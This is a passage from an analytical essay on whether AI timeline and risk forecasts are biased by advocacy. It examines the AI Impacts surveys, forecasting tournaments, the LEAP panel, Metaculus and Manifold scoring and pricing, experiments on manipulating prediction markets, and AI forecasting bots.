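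The forecasters said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions. Advocacy seems most likely to have affected how quickly they published and how confident they were in the results. People who believe a pause is needed within months have a good reason to publish before they finish checking, and the same belief makes an alarming result feel more solid than it is. The post contains no sign that they adjusted the numbers to suit the recommendation, and it reports the mid-2028 result along with the earlier ones.

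### Why a pause couldn't refute the forecast

If the leading companies take the group's advice and pause in January 2027, the forecast's condition won't be met and, as with Christiano's estimate, nobody can test it. The group couldn't then fairly claim that the pause had prevented an intelligence explosion in 2027. If nobody slows down and the year ends without a superhuman AI researcher, that counts against the forecast.

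The condition is legitimate, because people who call for a pause need to say what they expect to happen without one. But "substantial" and "deliberate" are vague, and if the forecast turned out wrong, the group would have a motive to interpret them generously. For example, it is unclear whether one company delaying a training run by three months for extra safety tests would count as a substantial slowdown. The August forecast was even easier to excuse, because it assumed that development would go "as fast as is technically feasible", which no company quite manages. The November wording is better, but the group could improve it further by saying now how long a delay, at how many companies, would cancel the forecast.

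The group could also publish an unconditional forecast beside the conditional one. Suppose it thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 65 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 5 percent chance with one. If it also gives a slowdown a 20 percent chance, the overall probability is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 5 = 53 percent. Anyone could score that forecast at the end of 2027, whether or not the companies slowed down.

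Even with a pause, some of the reasoning could be checked. METR could repeat its estimate before any slowdown began, and a much lower figure would immediately undermine the forecast. In 2025 the group also made a related bet with Diego Basch, staking $100 at even odds that a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. The published terms don't include a provision for a pause, so the group may have to pay if the companies stop before building one.

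## Are expert surveys of AI risk tilted towards alarm or reassurance?

The AI Futures Project is a small group whose policy views are easy to look up. A survey of thousands of researchers should be less prone to bias, because its result doesn't depend much on what any one of them wants. But the result can still tilt depending on who is invited, who responds, how the questions are phrased, and how the organisers reduce the answers to a single number.

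Advocacy bias could enter at any of these four points. Organisers who want AI regulated, or left alone, could invite allies, write leading questions or publish only the figure that best supports their case, and campaigners could make a point of replying. Most tilts probably have more ordinary causes. Busy people skip surveys, and people who rarely deal in probabilities give different answers when the same question is worded differently.

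### Twenty thousand emails

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, which produced the dates 2047 and 2116 that Sarma and colleagues cite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 wave. The team collected the names of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of these, 2,778 (15 percent) answered.

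The organisers had almost no room to pick allies for the mailing list, since anyone with a paper at the right conference could get an email. But the list misses most economists and security officials, and researchers at companies that keep their work private.

The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, but it named the organisers and linked to their earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed that risk would come up. AI Impacts also tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. This was generous pay for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and payment is useful here because it attracts people who have no particular interest in AI risk.

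The organisers' ties are easier to criticise. The research was paid for by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also fund AI safety groups. The acknowledgements list dozens of people, including Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, but don't specify how each helped.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to the charge of rigging by saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then put the bias back. This is a good answer, and AI Impacts also registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data. But funders and organisers can influence what people talk about through the choice of questions, without altering any answers. AI Impacts asked nearly every respondent about extinction-level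 outcomes twice. A labour ministry surveying the same people would probably have asked more about jobs.

### The silent 85 percent

Selection bias would arise if the people who answered held different views from those who didn't. To look for it, Grace and colleagues looked up public records on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among those who answered as among those who didn't, and women were 66 percent as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to answer as the average researcher, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

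These gaps don't all bias the results in the same direction. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than others did, and their median answer to the extinction questions was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for Europeans and North Americans. A sample with a proportionate share of Asian researchers would therefore show slightly more alarm.

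Such comparisons can't reveal whether, among people of the same sex, region and seniority, the worried ones were keener to reply. Some arithmetic shows how much that would matter. About 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. If researchers who think this way were k times as likely to answer as the others, then

true odds = (58/42) / k.

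If worried researchers were 1.4 times as likely to respond as unworried ones (k = 1.4), about half of all researchers would put the risk at 5 percent or more, and the median estimate would be about 5 percent. A ratio of 1.4 is plausible, since response rates differed by more than that between industry researchers and the rest. The claim that most AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent or more therefore depends on worried and unworried researchers having responded at fairly similar rates.

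The claim that many researchers take the danger seriously is much more robust. About 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If only 10 percent of all researchers held that view, they must have been five and a half times as likely as other researchers to answer the survey.

AI Impacts also points out that the median answer on extinction was the same 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Someone who has barely considered the subject is unlikely to fill in a survey in order to campaign about it. Only about 10 percent of respondents had thought about it "a great deal". These figures make it hard to believe that safety campaigners produced the result, but they are weaker evidence on whether unconcerned researchers skewed it by ignoring the invitation.

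Few people could have quit over the alarming questions, because 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5 percent even if the 5 percent who quit were all among the least worried, and the least worried 5 percent of the rest skipped the second extinction question.

People can also try to influence policy by declining to take a survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. If many people declined for that reason, the survey would overstate the field's alarm, but twelve replies can't show whether this happened.

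The results of that 2024 wave should have replaced the 2023 figures by now, but in October 2025 AI Impacts described them as "coming soon", and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 wave as the most recent large survey. There is no sign that AI Impacts held the results back because of what they contain. But people who quote the 2023 figures as what AI researchers think are relying on opinions that are now three years old.

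### One event, two dates

AI Impacts asked one group of respondents when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked another group about "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. The pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

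An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart, and AI Impacts also found gaps of more than sixty years in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all jobs, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs, such as a surgeon's, may make people more cautious than thinking about "every task".

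The form of the answer matters as well. Half of the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The others gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within a set number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, people who named years put the even chance 17 years away. Those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. (For this question the longest period was 40 years instead of the usual 50, because of a slip in an earlier survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency.)

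These effects look like ordinary error, because the same organisers wrote both versions, assigned them at random and published the results. But advocates can still quote whichever date suits them, 2047 if they want urgent action or 2116 if they want people to calm down, and either way they will be citing the largest survey of its day accurately.

Changes between survey waves are more informative than the forecast dates, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Anything confusing about the questions probably confused respondents in both years, so their expectations really did change.

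Turning the answers into a date also takes some judgement. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve choices. For example, averaging someone who is sure of 2030 with someone who is sure of 2100 gives a curve that stays at exactly 50 percent for seventy years, and there is no basis in the data for choosing one of those years as the forecast. Having thousands of varied answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

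### Five percent of what?

Every respondent was asked to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly all also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave 10 percent or more |
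|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control is twice as high. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. An organiser who wanted a frightening number could have asked only about loss of control. AI Impacts asked all versions of the question and leads with the 5 percent figure.

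The 5 percent median covers more than human extinction. AI Impacts added disempowerment to the question on purpose, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. Anyone who shortens the result to "researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction" therefore tilts it towards alarm, perhaps without noticing.

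The choice of average makes a similar difference. On the question that everyone answered, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. On the three extinction questions, the means were roughly 14 to 19 percent. A few very worried respondents can raise the mean a lot. If five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 percent, the median is 5 and the mean is nearly 18. The median describes the typical respondent better, but it would still be 5 if the last two researchers changed their answers to 99 percent, a change policymakers would surely want to know about.

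Other results from the same survey sound much more reassuring. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. More than half thought people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 39 percent chose something faster than the current speed and 35 percent something slower, with only 5 percent choosing "much slower". Respondents don't seem to have taken part because they wanted a pause, although 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

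Wording had an even larger effect on members of the public. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament whose organisers also surveyed college graduates. Some graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked the ordinary question.

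If AI researchers react the same way, their 5 percent means very little. Grace doubts that they do, because a person who believes in one chance in a million would type 0 or 1 into a percentage box, not 5. She also points out that the lower answers may not be better, which seems right. The lightning example pulls people towards tiny numbers, just as a box marked "percent" may pull them towards larger ones, and there is no obviously neutral way to ask.

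### Experts against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether argument could settle such differences. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. They had four months to discuss their forecasts, with rewards for accuracy and for good arguments.

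The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high. Few AI experts took part, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their median runs from 0.49 to 10 percent, so the gap could be much smaller or larger.

Many of the experts the organisers invited had ties to the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the main threats to humanity, so advocacy bias is a reasonable suspicion. In the tournament's first report, in 2023, about 42 percent of the experts said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with about 9 percent of superforecasters.

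But specialists in nuclear and biological risks, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger from AI, also gave a median of 2 percent for AI extinction. The experts were also generally gloomier than superforecasters. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' median for human extinction from any cause as 6 percent, against 1 percent for superforecasters. Perhaps people who study disasters for a living come to expect them, or perhaps superforecasters, who built their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two, are too quick to predict that nothing will happen.

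Four months of argument barely changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues note that this would be odd if participants were carefully weighing evidence. They find it less odd if people look to confirm what they already believe, especially on questions so far in the future that they will never face embarrassment for being wrong. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

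A campaigner who wanted to exaggerate safely would leave the same pattern, because only the short-run forecasts will face a test soon. So would an honest person who thinks that AI becomes dangerous only once it is much more capable. Superforecasters who shrugged off the long-run danger were equally safe from correction. (On the short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.)

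In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly. Nine of the skeptical group were superforecasters. The institute found most of the concerned group through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism community.

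At the end, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 percent and the sceptics' about 0.1 percent. But both groups gave roughly a one in three chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, so much of their disagreement was about how soon it might happen. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one group was simply inventing the danger or that the other was simply dismissing it.

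### The monthly panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a broader group each month, with the aim of mapping the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

The experts on this panel no longer look more alarmed than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May, reports a median AGI date of 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. In the next wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62 percent and the public 35 percent.

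Superforecasters have not necessarily adopted the experts' view. The institute asked many of the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The average rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, so some people did change their minds. But none of these questions is about extinction, and the panel's experts include economists and industry leaders who might have been just as calm in 2022. Including them could close the gap between the groups even if no one changed their mind.

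LEAP asked for conditional forecasts about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress up to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates for 2050 and 2100 in the bottom row are five times those in the top row, so a report that quotes only the bottom row will sound much more alarming. The institute published both, which is good practice because the difference reflects how fast AI develops, not how nervous the experts are.

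In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Losing $100 billion is far less severe than losing 800 million people, so the two panels may not disagree much, even though the MIT results look much more pessimistic than LEAP's.

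In the first wave of LEAP, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid futures and asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each one fitted best. The average answer for the rapid future was 23 percent, which the institute announced as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal objected that the share of panelists expected to choose a future is different from the probability of that future. If every panelist were certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid, the average answer would be 23 percent even though nobody gave rapid progress any chance.

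The institute changed the wording of its report. The mistake may have made fast progress look more or less likely than panelists thought, and nobody can recover their probabilities from the answers they gave. Not knowing the direction of the error is typical of an honest slip, since an advocate would more likely have made an error with a known direction.

### Do worried people choose the field?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who fear AI are more likely to become AI risk specialists, so the opinions of specialists partly reflect who chose to enter the field. Even a survey that reached every specialist would have this bias.

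Self-selection can have a large effect even if everyone is honest. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 computer science students are very worried about AI. If 20 percent of the worried students and 1 percent of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 20 very worried members and 9 others. Before doing any research, nearly 70 percent of the field's members are very worried, compared with 10 percent of all the students.

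Their argument is a good reason not to treat a poll of safety researchers as a neutral expert verdict. It applies less to the AI Impacts survey, which invited researchers from the whole field and got a median of 5 percent even from those who had hardly thought about the subject. It also doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, since people who are right to worry about something also tend to work on it.

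Studying a danger might make people worry about it. On the extinction questions, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may have thought more about the subject because they were already concerned. Forecasters may also be influenced by the people around them, as Lifland thinks he was in his own timelines.

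The persuasion tournament comes closer to testing the idea that anyone who studies AI risk will come to fear it, because its superforecasters hadn't chosen the field but spent months on it. They hardly became more worried, which counts against the idea, although superforecasters may be unusually hard to convince.

Industry jobs could instead select for optimists. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a reason not to take a job building it, while those who do take one, and often own shares in the company, have a reason to think it will turn out well. Industry researchers answered the AI Impacts survey less often, but there is little sign that this made its results too gloomy. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability of extinction, 5 percent, and industry respondents were only slightly more hopeful about extremely good outcomes. However, the survey sampled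 researchers who publish at conferences, so it mostly missed the executives and investors with the most to gain from reassurance.

### What would campaigning look like?

If AI experts put the probability of an event at 3 percent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent, at least one group is badly wrong, but both may be reporting exactly what they believe. Such a gap can come from differences in their training, their friends, the evidence they trust or the kind of person who joins each group. Deliberately slanting forecasts to influence policy would produce much the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't show whether either group is doing so.

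An organiser would have to change what people stand to gain, and see whether their answers change, to catch them shading those answers. AI Impacts did something a little like this in 2022, when it sent out invitations under different logos, including one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity. Response rates were 8 or 9 percent whichever logo people saw. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, and it tested who would reply, not what they would say.

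A better test would be to tell a random half of the respondents that legislators will read the results before voting on an AI bill, and the other half that only researchers will see them. If the first half reported a median risk of 10 percent and the second half 5 percent, some respondents would be adjusting their answers to influence readers. If the medians matched, that would be fairly good evidence that respondents were reporting honestly, even if they were all wrong about the risk.

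## Are forecasting platforms and prediction markets tilted?

Unlike surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets reward accuracy, so people who slant a forecast to influence policy should lose points or money to people who don't. This penalty deters slanted forecasts fairly well on questions that close within months, but it works badly for AGI, which may be years away, and hardly at all for human extinction.

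### How a crowd becomes a number

Metaculus asks each user for a probability, or for a spread of probability over dates, and publishes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Users stake no money, and Metaculus excludes bots from the median by default. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that experts can't "size" their bets there, so an uninformed guess counts as much as an expert's forecast. That limit also stops a rich campaigner from buying extra influence.

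Metaculus gives newer forecasts much more weight than older ones. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the nth of N has a weight proportional to e^(√n − √N). With 1,900 forecasters, about the number on the main AGI question, the newest 60 carry roughly half the total weight. The published date therefore largely reflects the views of a few dozen people who updated recently and presumably follow AI news closely. An organised group of a few dozen could shift it.

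On Manifold, users trade against a program. A "yes" share pays one unit of the site's currency, mana, if the event happens, and a "no" share pays one if it doesn't. If the program holds y yes shares and n no shares, it sets the price of a yes share at n/(n + y) for small purchases, and it keeps y × n constant. Suppose it holds 1,000 of each, so the price is 50 percent. A trader pays 105.5 mana to buy yes shares. The program turns this into 105.5 shares of each kind, then gives the trader 201 yes shares to bring the product back to one million. That leaves it with 904.5 yes shares and 1,105.5 no shares, which puts the price at 55 percent. In late 2023 a dollar bought 100 mana, so this five-point move would have cost about $1.06.

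Polymarket and Kalshi work more like stock exchanges. Traders post offers to buy or sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and people read a trade at 30 cents as a 30 percent chance that it will. Traders with more money can influence the price more.

### Who forecasts, and who pays?

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) cites, with some caution, an informal survey which found that Manifold's users were mostly male and mostly American, and leaned Democratic. Many felt some attachment to effective altruism, and most to the "rationalist" movement, both of which worry about AI.

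Less is publicly known about the people who forecast AI on Metaculus. Effective altruism and AI are among the site's main topics, and Metaculus describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes. It says that individual biases tend to cancel out in a crowd, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way", a condition that may well fail for questions about AI.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of Metaculus's two founders, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. Metaculus earns money by running tournaments with nonprofits and government agencies and by selling forecasts to businesses. None of this shows that anyone has tampered with a forecast, and tampering would be hard to hide because the median is calculated from users' predictions with a public formula. The founders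 and partners have more influence over which questions are asked. Anyone can propose a question, but moderators appointed by Metaculus choose which ones to publish.

Commercial markets are selective for a different reason. Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because sports betting attracts more customers. A conditional question such as "What happens to the risk if this law passes?" would be more useful to policymakers than "Which company will have the best model in June?", but the second is easier to settle and probably more fun to bet on.

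### Weak AGI and strong AGI

Metaculus runs two questions on when AGI will arrive. The "weak" one, which Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020, requires a single system to do four things. As *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists them, it must:

- pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner silver prize, an award for humanlike chatbots;
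- score 90 percent on multiple-choice puzzles that take some knowledge of the world;
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

The "strong" question requires a system to hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and have a robot body. According to the copy of the rules in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979-era Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.

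| When | Median for weak AGI | Median for strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The last value comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. When Metaculus last showed the two medians side by side, they were three years and two months apart. A journalist can honestly report either 2027 or 2030 as the year forecasters expect "AGI".

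The weak date can be too early for readers who take "AGI" to mean a machine that can do most jobs, because a system might pass the weak tests without having that ability. The strong date can be too late for readers worried about runaway AI research, because a system that did all of a company's AI research wouldn't count as strong AGI if it couldn't assemble a model car.

Forecasts differ again when the questions are looser. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects figures from Metaculus and Manifold, put the chance of AGI arriving before 2030 at 55 percent. Its median date therefore fell between Metaculus's dates for weak and strong AGI at the time.

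In mid-2026, the Metaculus median for strong AGI was 2033, while the LEAP panel's median was 2050, even though the panel's definition of AGI doesn't require a robot. The definitions differ in other ways too, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 17-year gap. Metaculus users probably expect faster progress than the panel's experts, but this doesn't show which group is biased.

The Metaculus figure is also not independent of the forecasters discussed earlier. Users have added the AI Futures Project's November post to the question's list of "key factors", where it is labeled as bringing AGI closer. Another entry on the list reads "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself".

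### Eight points for eight years

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It averages the score over the whole scheduled life of a question, and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. This prevents a form of cheating, but it has an odd effect on AGI. The weak question opened in 2020 and is due to close in 2200. Suppose AGI arrives in September 2027, and somebody has held the best-scoring forecast the site allows, worth 183 points, since the first day. The final score is

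183 × 7.6 / 180 = 7.7 points.

A typical score on a question like this is 14 points. The points therefore give people almost no reason to think hard about when AGI will arrive, and a campaigner who entered a date they didn't believe would lose very few of them.

Metaculus acknowledges that users could get decent scores by repeating the community's forecast, because the median beats most individuals. Many tournaments therefore hide the community forecast at first, but on the AGI questions it has been visible for years. Copying it is easier than disagreeing, because a user who disagrees has to do research and risk a worse score for a reward that may be a decade away.

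Traders can sell before a question closes, so they can profit without waiting for AGI. But a trader who plans to sell next year is betting on what other traders will believe then. Someone who is sure that AGI is far off can still lose money by betting against it just before an exciting product launch.

Small errors can survive for the same reason. AI Digest's list showed an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2039 and a 78 percent chance before 2040. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one. If both were market prices, a trader could buy "no" on 2039 for 20 cents and "yes" on 2040 for 78 cents, and be sure to get back at least a dollar. But the guaranteed profit is only two cents on 98, and the trader might have to wait 13 years for it.

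### A bet nobody can collect

A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing to its owner, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. Sellers keep the sale price in every future where they survive. The price should therefore fall towards zero whether the true risk is 0.1 percent or 50 percent.

The same problem affects points on Metaculus. If humanity survives, a user who believes extinction has a 20 percent chance would earn 68 points for an honest forecast, but almost 100 for forecasting 0.1 percent, the lowest the site allows. The honest forecast scores better only if humanity goes extinct, when no one would be alive to benefit from the points.

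Metaculus users gave a median 1 percent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The incentive to play for points pushes this figure down, so it is weak evidence that the risk is low. But if everyone were playing for points, the median would be 0.1 percent. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists the wish to be right and to contribute to a public resource among the motives of the platform's forecasters, and many of them seem to have acted on these when answering this question.

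People can bet on extinction if the doubter pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. The terms are weak evidence of how likely either man thought extinction was, because doubling the money in 13 years is a real return of about 5.5 percent a year. That would be unremarkable for a personal loan between people who both expected to survive.

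### Moving a market for a dollar

Rasooly and Rozzi ran the largest test of whether someone can move a prediction market's price and make the change last. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, to three groups. They bought YES shares in one group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought NO shares in another until it fell by five, and left the third alone. They skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move, so the trades together can't have cost much more than $1,100.

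The trades, single bets of a dollar or two, opened a 10-point gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. At that point, the average price was still almost three points from where it would have been without the bet.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. Within a week, prices moved back by 33 percent in markets where the number of traders was above the median, and by 17 percent where it was below. An outside estimate also gives traders a reason to distrust a strange price. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus recovered 47 percent, compared with 23 percent for the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

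The effect also appeared in markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 of these markets on Manifold, moving each by four points at an average cost of $15.72. The gap seemed to shrink faster than it had with play money, but it was still there after six days.

Earlier researchers had mostly found that manipulation had no lasting effect. Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses in the 1990s and cancelled them shortly before the race, and the odds returned to normal within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets on the 2000 American presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, and didn't find the lasting effects that Rasooly and Rozzi did. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded in a 2004 review that manipulation had little visible effect beyond a short transition.

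These results may all be right. Racing bettors largely agree on what the odds should be, and they find out within the hour who was correct. Fifteen bets on two related markets are also too few to detect a small change that lasts for weeks. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a false price survives when traders start out disagreeing and treat the price as evidence. AGI markets fit that description much better than horse races do. The experiment left out markets that closed after 2025, partly because the researchers suspected that very long markets might be easier to manipulate.

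A three-point shift would hardly matter for a forecast of AGI before 2030, since 58 percent reads much like 55, but it would matter for a small risk. In the simple Manifold market above, moving the price from 1 to 4 percent costs 104 mana, about the same as moving it from 50 to 55. A dollar could have quadrupled the forecast probability of a catastrophe, at least until someone bet against it. Larger markets cost far more to move, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on Polymarket or Kalshi. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a shift there might last longer, because other traders would need more money to reverse it.

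Rasooly and Rozzi review political attempts to move prediction markets, all of which concern elections. American politicians used to bet on themselves to look like winners, and somebody tried to move a market on the 1999 Berlin state election. Rasooly and Rozzi moved AI markets themselves, but in random directions and for research. To show that a campaigner had moved one for political effect, an investigator would need to know who made the trades and why, and what the price would have been without them. Rasooly and Rozzi could estimate that price because they assigned their trades at random, but someone investigating a suspicious jump in the odds of an AI disaster won't have random assignment to rely on.

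### Machines join the crowd

Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests between teams of AI forecasters and its own professional forecasters, who have excellent records. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The score compares the ten best bots with ten professionals, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Contest | Bots' average score against professionals |
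|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate comparison. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI.

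ForecastBench compares current AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024, adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts are two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus contests avoid this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions during the same period.

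### Would machines be more neutral?

AI forecasters have no careers to protect or friends in the safety movement, but they can inherit the tilt of their sources. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none had demonstrably beaten the market price it was shown. If AI forecasters rely on market prices, a wrong price will affect their forecasts too. Combining more bots won't necessarily help. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

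The instructions given to forecasting bots can also tilt their forecasts. Metaculus tells its in-house bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for most questions but may be bad for questions about AI. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He cites their estimate in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

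AI systems could be most useful for conditional questions, which are tedious for people and unprofitable for markets. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems are probably still worse than top superforecasters.

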